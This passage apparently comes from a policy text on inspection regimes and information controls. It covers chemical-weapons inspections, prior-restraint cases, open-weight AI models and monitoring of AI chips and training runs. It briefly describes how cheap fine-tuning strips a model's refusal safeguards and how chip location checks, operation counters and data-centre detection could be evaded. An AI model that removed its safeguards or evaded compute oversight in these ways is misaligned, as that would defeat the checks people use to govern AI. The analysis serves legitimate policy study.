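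European Union judges have also been stricter than the Supreme Court about searches with a hidden purpose. In 2011, European Commission officials inspected the railway company Deutsche Bahn over its electricity prices. The Commission had told them beforehand about an unrelated suspicion involving a subsidiary, and they left with documents about it. The EU's highest court annulled the two further inspections prompted by those documents. In *Burger*, by contrast, the majority did not object that nobody could explain why the police had picked that junkyard on that day.

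### Foreign inspectors in a chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons in 193 countries. Many of their ingredients have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into ballpoint ink and can also become mustard gas. The convention therefore covers thousands of private plants that have nothing to do with weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects them. The duties depend on the chemical and the amount a plant handles in a year:

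| Chemical | Declare from | Open to inspection from | Notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiodiglycol and most other close ingredients of weapons | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Phosgene and other mass-produced chemicals with a weapons use | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

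Take an American company that uses 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. A routine inspection goes roughly like this:

1. The company reports its figures to the Commerce Department each year, and the US government passes them to the OPCW.
2. The OPCW selects the plant and gives the government at least 48 hours' notice.
3. On arrival, the inspectors hear a briefing on safety and the layout of the plant. The company points out what it considers secret, and the two sides agree on a route.
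4. The inspectors walk the route, compare the equipment with the declaration and check the accounts for missing thiodiglycol.
5. If they want a sample, the plant's own staff can take it while they watch. The inspectors' portable analyser can run in a mode that reports only chemicals on the treaty's lists, so it doesn't reveal the recipe for the ink.
6. They give the government and the company their preliminary findings within a day of finishing.

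Two days' notice would ruin a junkyard inspection but does less damage at a chemical plant, where reactors and pipes are hard to move and chemical traces are hard to clean away. The greater weakness is coverage. Before the pandemic, the OPCW made 241 industrial inspections a year among roughly 5,000 declared sites, about one in twenty. These inspections are not known to have uncovered a secret weapons plant, which is unsurprising because a government making nerve gas would be unlikely to declare the site.

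Inspectors can reach undeclared buildings through a challenge inspection, which any member state may demand anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state can't refuse it. The OPCW's council can stop a frivolous request, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. The accused state gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It must soon start recording the vehicles that leave the site, bring the team to the perimeter within 36 hours of landing, and let it in within 108 hours of landing. The inspectors then have 84 hours to inspect the site.

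Inside, the host may use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The treaty lists the methods. Staff may:

- take sensitive papers out of the offices and log off the computers;
- put shrouds over equipment and displays;
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present;
- let the inspectors choose a certain number of rooms or buildings at random instead of entering all of them;
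- in exceptional cases, admit only one member of the team to a room.

Suppose the inspectors find a large covered object that the host describes as a missile part. If the host won't uncover it, it has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means. It might lift one corner of the cover, let them measure the object to confirm that it is too small for a reactor, or let them take a wipe sample from the floor beside it. If the host offers nothing, the inspectors report that, and other governments can draw their own conclusions.

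Governments have rehearsed challenge inspections, but none is known to have requested a real one in almost thirty years, even though the United States has publicly accused several members, including Russia and Iran, of breaking the treaty. A government that requested one might have to reveal its intelligence, would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and could face a request in return. Because nobody uses these inspections, they can deter only a little. The treaty's greatest success has been the destruction of all its members' declared stocks, some 72,000 tonnes, by July 2023. Yet Syria used sarin in 2017 after supposedly giving up its arsenal, and in 2018 a Russian nerve agent poisoned people in the English city of Salisbury.

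### The conditions Congress added

The treaty allows no reservations to its main articles, so American legislators put their limits into the Senate's 1997 conditions for ratification and the 1998 implementing law.

Under that law, the government first asks the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government applies to a magistrate judge for an administrative warrant and explains how the OPCW chose the plant, much as *Barlow's* requires. For a challenge inspection without consent, it needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. This standard is hard to meet when the suspicion comes from a foreign government that won't share its evidence. If the judge refused the warrant, the United States could breach the treaty, although the treaty lets a host take account of its constitutional rules on searches.

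The public can't obtain companies' declarations through freedom-of-information requests, and officials who wrongfully disclose confidential business information commit a crime. A company can sue the US government for losses from a stolen secret, even if an international inspector stole it. An FBI agent accompanies the inspection team, but staff of the environmental and workplace-safety agencies are barred from joining, so companies needn't fear that a treaty inspection will lead to a fine for an environmental or safety violation.

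Two other provisions go further, allowing the president to refuse any inspection that he thinks might threaten national security and barring samples from leaving the country for analysis. The treaty contains no such right of refusal. In protecting American secrets, Congress weakened its own country's power to inspect others, because any other government could claim the same right, and those that most need inspecting would find it most useful.

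### A programme that expired

The OPCW checks what chemical plants make, but it doesn't protect them from thieves or terrorists. From 2007 the United States ran a separate security programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). Companies had to report if they held any of about 300 chemicals above a threshold amount. Of roughly 45,000 facilities with hazardous chemicals, officials classed about 3,200 as high-risk. These had to meet 18 security standards, including those for fences, cyber security and background checks, and could expect an inspection about every two years.

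The programme had a sunset clause, so it would expire unless Congress renewed it. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) reports that an attempt to take up the bill in the Senate failed just before the recess. Senator Rand Paul argued that the rules burdened businesses, kept new businesses out of the market and duplicated other programmes. The last point had some support, since GAO had found in 2021 that six of eight other federal programmes overlapped with this one at certain facilities, though it also found that exemptions left gaps.

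The programme ended on 28 July. Companies no longer had to report their chemicals or follow their security plans, and about 160 inspections a month stopped. CISA ran the programme, and its web page *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* reports that more than a third of inspections had found security gaps. The agency was campaigning for the programme's renewal when it published this figure.

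Screening against the government's terrorist watchlist also stopped. Companies can still run credit checks, but they have no access to the list. At the end, the agency was continuously checking about 500,000 people, and some 9,000 new names arrived each month. An official said that the screening had identified "more than 10 individuals" with possible terrorist ties over its lifetime, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security*. The screening was cheap, at about 500,000 dollars a year for eight years, or at most 400,000 dollars for each person identified. That is good value if even one of them planned to release chlorine gas, but the published figures don't show whether any did or whether most were merely related to a suspect.

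Congress had not restored the programme by September 2026, when GAO published *Chemical Security* (2026). The agency's active staff for chemical security had fallen from 214 to 52 in a year. GAO recommended at least a voluntary way for companies to have their workers screened, but reports that the Department of Homeland Security did not agree.

Paul had predicted that "nobody will notice" the lapse. The Republican chairman of the House committee responsible, who had asked for a study of what ending the programme would do, said, "I guess we'll find out this way" (Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* quotes both). Three years later the agency had not assessed the effects, and it no longer kept the old inspection data in a form that GAO could readily review. Even three years without an attack would be weak evidence that the lapse was harmless,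 because attacks on chemical plants are rare.

Sunset clauses can do good. In 2015 an approaching expiry date helped push Congress into ending the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, and Senator Rand Paul was one of those who forced it to act. The chemical programme's clause was flawed because everything ended at once if the Senate ran out of time. Congress could have set separate expiry dates for the watchlist screening and the rules on fences, or kept existing duties in force for a year after a missed deadline. It could also have required the agency to evaluate the programme before each vote.

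### What surprise is worth

Inspections can change behaviour without doing much economic harm. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, writing in *Science* in 2012, compared Californian workplaces that safety inspectors had picked at random with similar ones they had not. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected firms, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. The study doesn't separate the effect of surprise from that of inspection, but a Danish trial did by randomly choosing which hospitals got advance notice of a quality inspection. The unannounced visits found no more faults than the announced ones, because a hospital can't fix bad routines in a few weeks. Surprise is worthwhile only where offenders can hide the evidence quickly, as when a junkyard gets rid of a stolen car in an afternoon.

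| Cost of entry | Safeguards | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked secrets | Shrouds, analysers that report only listed chemicals, penalties for disclosure, compensation | Inspectors remember what they see |
| Searches with a hidden purpose | Random selection, a written scope, a judge before or after, no staff from other agencies | Police may use evidence of other crimes that they come across |
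| Disruption | Business hours, limits on the number and length of visits | Predictable gaps between visits |

Most of these safeguards still allow surprise inspections. A judge can issue a warrant *ex parte*, without notifying the owner, and shrouding a machine takes minutes. Limits on the number of visits are the exception. The chemical treaty allows at most two routine inspections of a plant in a calendar year, so an operator whose plant has its second in May knows there won't be a third until January. Inspectors could instead limit the average number of visits and leave a small chance of another one at any time.

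The risk to guard against most carefully is that an inspection serves a hidden purpose, because this can discredit the whole regime. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, mostly as an excuse for obstructing them, and the reports gave it evidence. A government that wants companies or rival states to admit inspectors should keep its police and intelligence services off the inspection team, even where a court would allow them to join.

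## Restricting dangerous information

Inspectors can measure what is left in a chemical plant's tanks, but they can't account for a file this way, because anyone who has it can copy it for almost nothing and leave the original in place. A government that wants to contain dangerous information therefore has to act before people publish it. This often means prior restraint, an order or licensing rule that prevents publication rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts presume prior restraint is unconstitutional, though they have never ruled it out completely.

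### The hydrogen bomb article

US law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment somebody thinks of them. The Atomic Energy Act covers "all data" on designing, making or using atomic weapons, except what the government has released. Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* that the government doesn't have to show that an official classified the information or that anybody leaked it. A writer who works out a design from library books can break the law by publishing it, if he has reason to believe this would injure the United States or help a foreign country.

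In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article by freelance writer Howard Morland and asked it to check the technical details. Morland explained how a hydrogen bomb works and said he had used only unclassified sources. He and his editor wanted to show that official secrecy was preventing a proper debate about nuclear weapons. The department offered to help rewrite the secret passages, the magazine refused, and the government sued.

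In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from publishing those passages (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979). He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk" between wrongly silencing the magazine, which could be corrected later, and wrongly letting it publish, which could result in nuclear war.

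People who want to restrict AI before anyone has proved that it is dangerous often compare the worst result of publishing information with the ordinary result of banning its publication. They say little about how likely the worst result is, and they assume that a ban will keep the information secret.

The ban on Morland's article failed to keep the secret. According to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that gave the secret away. The department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper printed that too. The government gave up, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according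 to *The H-Bomb Case*. A later opinion in the same case, Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), publicly names the three key concepts.

The government dropped the case before a higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional, and the rule is still in force. Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a bomb. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so a country that has the design still has to obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

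### Encryption code

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report that compares AI with four earlier technologies, treats the American attempt to control encryption as a cautionary tale. Until the 1970s, hardly anyone outside government needed encryption. Then publicly funded academics invented a method that lets strangers communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop the funding. It also warned an engineering society that a conference on the subject would break arms export rules.

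After congressional hearings, the NSA began talks with universities in 1979 that eventually led to an agreement on a limited security review of research. That agreement weakened once banks and online shops needed encryption too. The government still classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export it only if they kept a spare key for the authorities.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence, and in 1995 he sued. He won in a federal trial court, and then in 1999 before the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. Judge Betty Fletcher found that the rules made scientists get a licence before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" over whom to refuse, and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. The court later withdrew her opinion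 to rehear the case, but the government relaxed most of the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Bernstein got most of what he wanted, but because the opinion was withdrawn, other judges don't have to follow it.

By then people were finding ways around the rules. The rules didn't cover printed books, so supporters of an encryption program called PGP printed its source code, shipped the books to Europe and scanned the pages back into a working program. Vermeer concludes that the controls probably did slow the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that determined users, who worried the NSA most, got it anyway. American firms lost customers to foreign competitors. Software makers also built in weak "export-grade" encryption to satisfy the rules, which made Americans' own communications less secure. As late as 2023, researchers found weaknesses linked to this practice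 in radios that emergency services use.

### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both with American public funding, altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier sent his results to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

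That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out the methods and the exact mutations. Because this was a request, it raised less of a constitutional problem than an injunction would have. The journals were willing to consider it if the government found a way to give the full results to scientists who needed them, for example to watch for the same mutations in wild birds. The government didn't manage to set up such a system. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its recommendation, by a unanimous vote for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

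The Netherlands went further and required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his final manuscript to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether a scientific paper needs such a licence.

Reviewing experiments before funding them has been a more durable control than suppressing their results. The US government has reviewed some risky experiments this way since 2012, and it has twice suspended funding for part of this work, most recently in May 2025. If a funder refuses an experiment, there are no results to suppress. But this control doesn't bind scientists with private money, and private companies pay for most advanced AI.

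### Files for printed guns

In 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files online for 3D-printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. The State Department ordered it to take them down, citing the arms export rules it had used against Bernstein. People had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times. The company sued in 2015, and *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) notes that the case settled before the courts resolved the free-speech question.

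Since November 2018, New Jersey has had its own law making it a crime to give anyone in the state who isn't a licensed gun manufacturer digital instructions that can program a printer to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed argued that all computer code is speech. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in February 2026 in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026). An earlier court had compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but which musicians use to communicate. Judge Cheryl Krause, writing for the appeals court, replied that code, unlike a score, can perform a task by itself. She added that nobody has a right to rob a bank, even though doing so would be an instructive way to teach bank robbery.

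Under her test, a judge must ask what kind of code it is, who is sending it to whom, how the recipient will use it and what ideas, if any, it conveys. The First Amendment does not protect code that only performs a function. The company lost because it had not explained what its various files did and declined a chance to rewrite its complaint.

The court never decided whether gun files are protected, so its ruling is narrower than some of its supporters claim. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, from a gun-control group that supported New Jersey in court, treats the ruling as confirmation that states may restrict these files. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) points out that the ruling also helps technology companies, which can now seek protection for code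 they can show is expressive. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expression to be protected. According to the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and by early December the justices had not said whether they would hear the case.

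Because of the law, this company now screens visitors to its website and turns away people abroad and New Jersey residents without a federal licence. But other people host copies of the same designs, and a state prosecutor can't do much about an anonymous website in another country.

In early 2026 New York's governor and legislators in Washington State and California therefore proposed requiring 3D printers to detect and refuse files for gun parts. Software in the printer would compare the shape of each object with a list of known gun parts, or try to recognise ones that aren't on the list. This is much harder than screening DNA, because a gun part can still work after a small change in shape, and many gun parts look like ordinary tubes and brackets. A broad filter would also block harmless objects such as plumbing fittings. Hobbyists can also replace a printer's software or build a printer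 from common motors and electronics. Such a rule would probably stop a curious teenager with a new printer, but not a determined gun maker.

Controlling the other components is more promising. Most durable home-made guns contain metal parts, and all guns need ammunition. In March 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that treats some kits of gun parts as firearms, so sellers have to put serial numbers on them and run background checks on buyers.

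### Why some controls last

| Information | Attempted control | How it spread | What a user still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb design | Court injunction | Newspapers printed letters | Bomb material and heavy industry |
| Encryption code | Export licence | Books, foreign software | An ordinary computer |
| Bird flu methods | Request to journals | Journals published in full | Virus or synthetic DNA, and a skilled laboratory |
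| Gun files | Export rules, state law | Copies online | A printer, ammunition and usually metal parts |

The information got out in all four cases. What happened next depended mainly on whether governments could control physical assets (last column). Vermeer finds that they could for nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering, but not for encryption, the case that went worst for them. He accepts that secrecy is often necessary. The United States still guards its bomb designs, but efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrate on fissile material, weapons tests and missiles, because officials can monitor those and can't undo a leak.

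Vermeer picked his four technologies partly because influential people already wanted to copy their rules for AI, so the four are not a fair sample of all dangerous information. The printed gun also suggests a refinement of his point, that a physical input helps the state only if it is scarce or few companies sell it. Making the gun requires a machine, but that machine is cheap and common.

### Publishing an AI model's weights

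A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. When a company keeps the weights on its own computers, customers can only send requests, and the company can refuse a request or close an account. Anyone with suitable hardware can copy, change and privately run an open-weight model, which is one whose weights have been published.

One reason to restrict publication is that nobody can reverse it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to selected researchers. About a week later somebody posted them on a public forum, and Meta's requests to take down copies did not remove them from circulation. If a closed model turns out to be useful for making a biological weapon, its developer can change it for every user the same day. A developer that has published the weights can only release a new version, which dangerous users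 have no reason to adopt.

Users can also remove the safeguards. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little further training, known as fine-tuning, can undo this. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers broke a model's safeguards with ten examples for less than 20 cents, and a British government finding that it can be done in minutes with a few dozen examples. He objects that restricting open weights would not solve the problem, because the same attack worked on a closed model whose owner let customers fine-tune it. But the owner of a closed model can inspect the training examples, test the altered model or stop offering the service, so his objection weakens the case for restriction less than he suggests.

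A more promising safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute reported that models they had trained this way resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing biology. But the models could still use such information if somebody supplied it in a prompt. They were also small compared with the leading models, which may be able to work out more of what is missing.

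Supporters of open weights answer that outsiders can examine a published model, find its faults and test remedies without the developer's permission. The experiment on removing dangerous material depended on this kind of access. Published models also limit the power of a few companies. Gomes cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that rent out computing), and only 30 of those offer the chips that advanced AI needs. A university or ministry elsewhere can download a small model and adapt it to its own language without sending citizens' data abroad or depending on a foreign company that can cut off access. Letting only a few companies and governments use the best AI would also be dangerous, for the reasons Barak gives about surveillance.

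The other main argument against banning the release of open-weight models is that a ban in one country accomplishes little when developers elsewhere still publish theirs. Chinese companies release many of the strongest open-weight models. Gomes argues that restriction without a supervised alternative pushes users towards foreign providers and private copies, where nobody can see what they do. His evidence shows that some users do move, but not that this is a greater risk than making a dangerous model freely available.

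How much a ban achieves depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The most capable models in late 2026 are closed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, though the lag varies by task and may have changed since. If a closed model acquires a dangerous ability today and a foreign developer will publish an equivalent in three months, a domestic ban on publishing delays the ability's release by at most three months. Judge Warren argued similarly that even if other countries would eventually get the hydrogen bomb, "time itself may be very important". Three months is enough time to patch many software flaws that a model could exploit, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

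For most models, the benefits of openness outweigh the risks because models of similar ability are already available. But when tests show that a model would give substantial new help to someone trying to kill large numbers of people, delaying the release of its weights even briefly can be worthwhile. The developer can offer supervised access while it looks for a remedy. Withholding weights unnecessarily is easier to correct than releasing them by mistake, because a company can't take back weights it has published.

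### Before release and after

No US federal law requires a developer to get permission before publishing a model. In January 2025 the government issued an export rule for the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the rule exempted published weights, and the next administration dropped it that May. Congress could pass a licensing law, and a judge applying Krause's test might find that weights are closer to a machine than to speech, because no human can read them and their main use is to run on a computer. A researcher who publishes weights so that colleagues can study how the model works would have a better claim to protection as speech, and a scientific paper describing how to train the model would have a much stronger one.

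A licensing law would have to avoid the faults that Fletcher found in the encryption rules. Congress could limit the law to models above a high threshold and list the dangerous abilities that justify refusing a license. It should also set a short deadline for the decision and let the developer go to court at once. If officials could block any model they considered harmful, they could misuse that power more easily, and courts would probably strike it down.

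The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses a systemic risk, and the model's developer must assess and reduce that risk even if the developer publishes the weights. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, and it can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Gomes points out that the threshold misses small models, and that someone who removes a model's safeguards uses far too little computing to be subject to the same duties.

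Once a model's weights are public, a government can't recall the copies people have saved on their own hard drives. It can ask the large hosting sites to remove the weights, which makes them harder to find. It can also prosecute people who use the model for crimes, and let victims sue companies that sell dangerous versions of it. These measures work on businesses and careless users, but are unlikely to deter someone who is planning mass murder. Governments can still control other things such a person needs. A designer of biological weapons may still have to order synthetic DNA, and anyone who wants to run a very large model at scale needs many specialised chips. Vermeer warns that controls on chips will become less effective if people can eventually build dangerous models on ordinary computers.

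## Counting AI chips and training runs

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which officials can count. Many proposals for overseeing AI therefore borrow from nuclear law. Governments would track advanced chips as they track plutonium, register the large data centres that house them, make developers declare large training runs, and verify the declarations. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI, while Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. These proposals differ because the IAEA checks governments, while the commission licenses companies.

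The case for controlling compute, or processing power, is that it is much easier than controlling algorithms or finished models. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, exporters can withhold chips, and the size of a run can be expressed as a number of arithmetic operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and finds that they range from methods in daily use to ideas without a prototype.

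### How many chips a run takes

California's AI law begins to apply to training runs at 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. During training it spends much of its time waiting for data, so it performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

1. Ninety days contain 90 × 86,400 ≈ 7.8 million seconds.
2. In that time one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ useful operations.
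3. The run therefore needs 10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips.

At roughly 30,000 dollars each, the 32,000 chips would cost almost a billion dollars. With their servers and cooling, they might draw 1.4 kilowatts each, or 45 megawatts in total, which is hard to hide. But the developer could also do the same training run with 8,000 of these chips over a year, or with 6,400 chips that are five times as fast over 90 days. A registry would therefore have to record how fast each chip is, and officials could not set a fixed number of chips as a threshold, as they can with the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

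Chips are easier to count than plutonium powder because they are separate objects with serial numbers. But they break, change owners and sit in warehouses, which makes them harder to track. If 1 percent of the chips in a registry of three million were unaccounted for, that would be 30,000 chips, nearly enough for the training run described above.

### Following a chip from the factory

A chip registry would give each advanced chip an identity at the factory and record every owner until the chip was destroyed. Ansari thinks such a registry would need engineering work but no new science. Officials could easily watch the start of the supply chain, because fewer than two dozen plants worldwide made the more advanced kinds of chip in 2023. The registry would be weaker further down the chain, where it would rely on owners to report resales, as a gun registry does. It would also reveal how much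 computing power each company and country has, which companies treat as a trade secret and armed forces treat as a military secret.

A location check could find chips that their owners moved without reporting it. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip moved to Beijing, some 4,500 kilometres away, can't reply in less than 30 milliseconds.

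A slow reply proves much less, because the network may just be busy. A smuggler who extracted the secret key could also put it on a computer in Singapore, which would reply in place of the missing chip. The H100 already has a protected area that could hold the key. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than a million dollars over several years. The check reveals roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing. That is a small intrusion for most companies, but an army might not want to disclose even its chips' locations.

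### What Congress is about to require

US law did not require location checks in early December 2026, but Congress was close to requiring them. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes the main bill, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March. The bill would require the Commerce Department to introduce location verification for advanced AI chips, and manufacturers to report credible information about diverted chips. The department would also study further safeguards.

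The AI Overwatch Act would require a licence to export chips above a certain level of power and forbid exporting chips above a higher level to "countries of concern". Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the committee approved it in January by 42 votes to 2, although David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, objected that it would limit the president's freedom to negotiate with China.

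On 3 December the last senator whose consent the sponsors needed agreed to add both bills and a third on chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed people familiar with the negotiations cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measures will probably become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the momentum to a scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping restricted chips reach China.

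The Senate has also passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information. Its sponsor's office says at least eight Chinese smuggling networks have each made deals worth more than $100 million, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At $30,000 a chip, $100 million buys about 3,300 chips, enough for a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Rewards may work well here because smuggling on this scale involves many people who could report it. The bill would also give whistleblowers a safe place to report, which the scientists who knew about He Jiankui's edited embryos did not have.

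All of these bills concern exported chips. They would help officials notice if chips sold to Malaysia turned up in China, but they don't require anyone to count the chips in American data centres or declare a training run.

### Finding data centres and checking declarations

An executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and about computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

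A developer could have passed the reporting threshold for training runs without passing the one for clusters. A cluster needs about 100,000 H100s at full speed to reach 10²⁰ operations a second, but 32,000 would have been enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. If the developer had then failed to declare the run, the government could not have found it from its list of clusters. A registration threshold for clusters has to account for how much computing a smaller cluster can do over months.

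Officials can look for undeclared data centres in electricity records and in infrared satellite images that show their heat. This works for a data centre that draws 45 megawatts, but is much less promising for a training run like that of BLOOM, a 2022 language model, which drew about 150 kilowatts on average. Electricity use also doesn't show whether a cluster is training an AI model or simulating the climate, and Ansari found no study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm. Software that combines electricity use with network traffic and other signals has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who tries to disguise the work.

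Suppose that a developer declares a run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below a limit of 10²⁶. Proposals for checking the figure combine several steps:

1. Counters on each chip record how many operations it has performed.
2. During training, software regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model and sends inspectors a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the copy.
3. Inspectors choose a stretch of training between two copies and repeat it on a computer that both sides trust. The result should match the later copy.
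4. Inspectors visit the data centre and compare the chips with the registry, since hidden chips would not appear in the developer's records.

The visit needs no new technology. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner might manipulate them. Researchers have described how to repeat part of a training run, but they have no protocol that is both secure and efficient. In the meantime, regulators rely on the numbers companies give them.

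| Step | What exists | What is only proposed | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track chips | Customs data, export licences | Registry of owners | Each owner's computing power |
| Locate chips | Protected area on some chips | Mandatory checks, network of servers | Rough location |
| Register data centres | Electricity records, satellite images | Duty to register | Size and site of each centre |
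| Declare runs | Companies' own figures | Notice before a run begins | Timing and scale of new models |
| Verify runs | Inspections, simple counters | Secure counters, repeated training | Possibly the model and its training data |

Chipmakers would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, and it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. Ansari's main conclusion is that the tools an international treaty would need most are the least ready. By the time these tools work, China may be making enough advanced chips of its own that the United States and its allies could no longer decide what goes into them.

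Ansari recommends holding the counters to the IAEA's standard for seals, which is that tampering must be detectable. The counters don't have to be impossible to break, because although a government with a good laboratory can open a chip and alter it, altering thousands would be very slow and would leave traces.

Some designs also include an off switch. A chip would need its licence renewed from time to time, and without renewal it might slow to 1 percent of its normal speed. This would give whoever issues the licences power over other countries' hospitals and banks as well as their AI laboratories. The IAEA can't switch off a reactor, and few states would have accepted its inspectors if it could.

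### A threshold that moves

The European Union and California both use training compute to decide which models deserve special attention, but their thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| H100 chips for a 90-day run | About 3,200 | About 32,000 |
| Second test | None, but the Commission can add smaller models it considers as risky | Heavier duties if yearly revenue exceeds 500 million dollars |
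| Can the developer object? | Yes, by showing that the model poses no systemic risk | No similar procedure |
| Who can change the number? | European Commission | State legislature |

The European rule covers more companies, and the Commission can correct mistakes in either direction. California's rule is more predictable and spares smaller firms the heaviest duties. Both use compute as a proxy for danger, which is harder to measure. The proxy becomes less accurate every year because researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

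Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. If that continues, the compute needed after *t* months is 10²⁶ × 2^(−t/8):

| Years from now | Operations for the same performance | H100 chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
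| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 1,400 |
| 5 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 180 |

The compute needed to train a model that just reaches California's threshold today would fall below the EU's threshold after about 27 months. After five years, training an equivalent model would require about 250 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to detect. These estimates are uncertain. The compute needed could plausibly halve every five to 14 months, which puts the number of chips required after two years between about 1,200 and 9,800. Any figure in this range is a problem for a fixed threshold.

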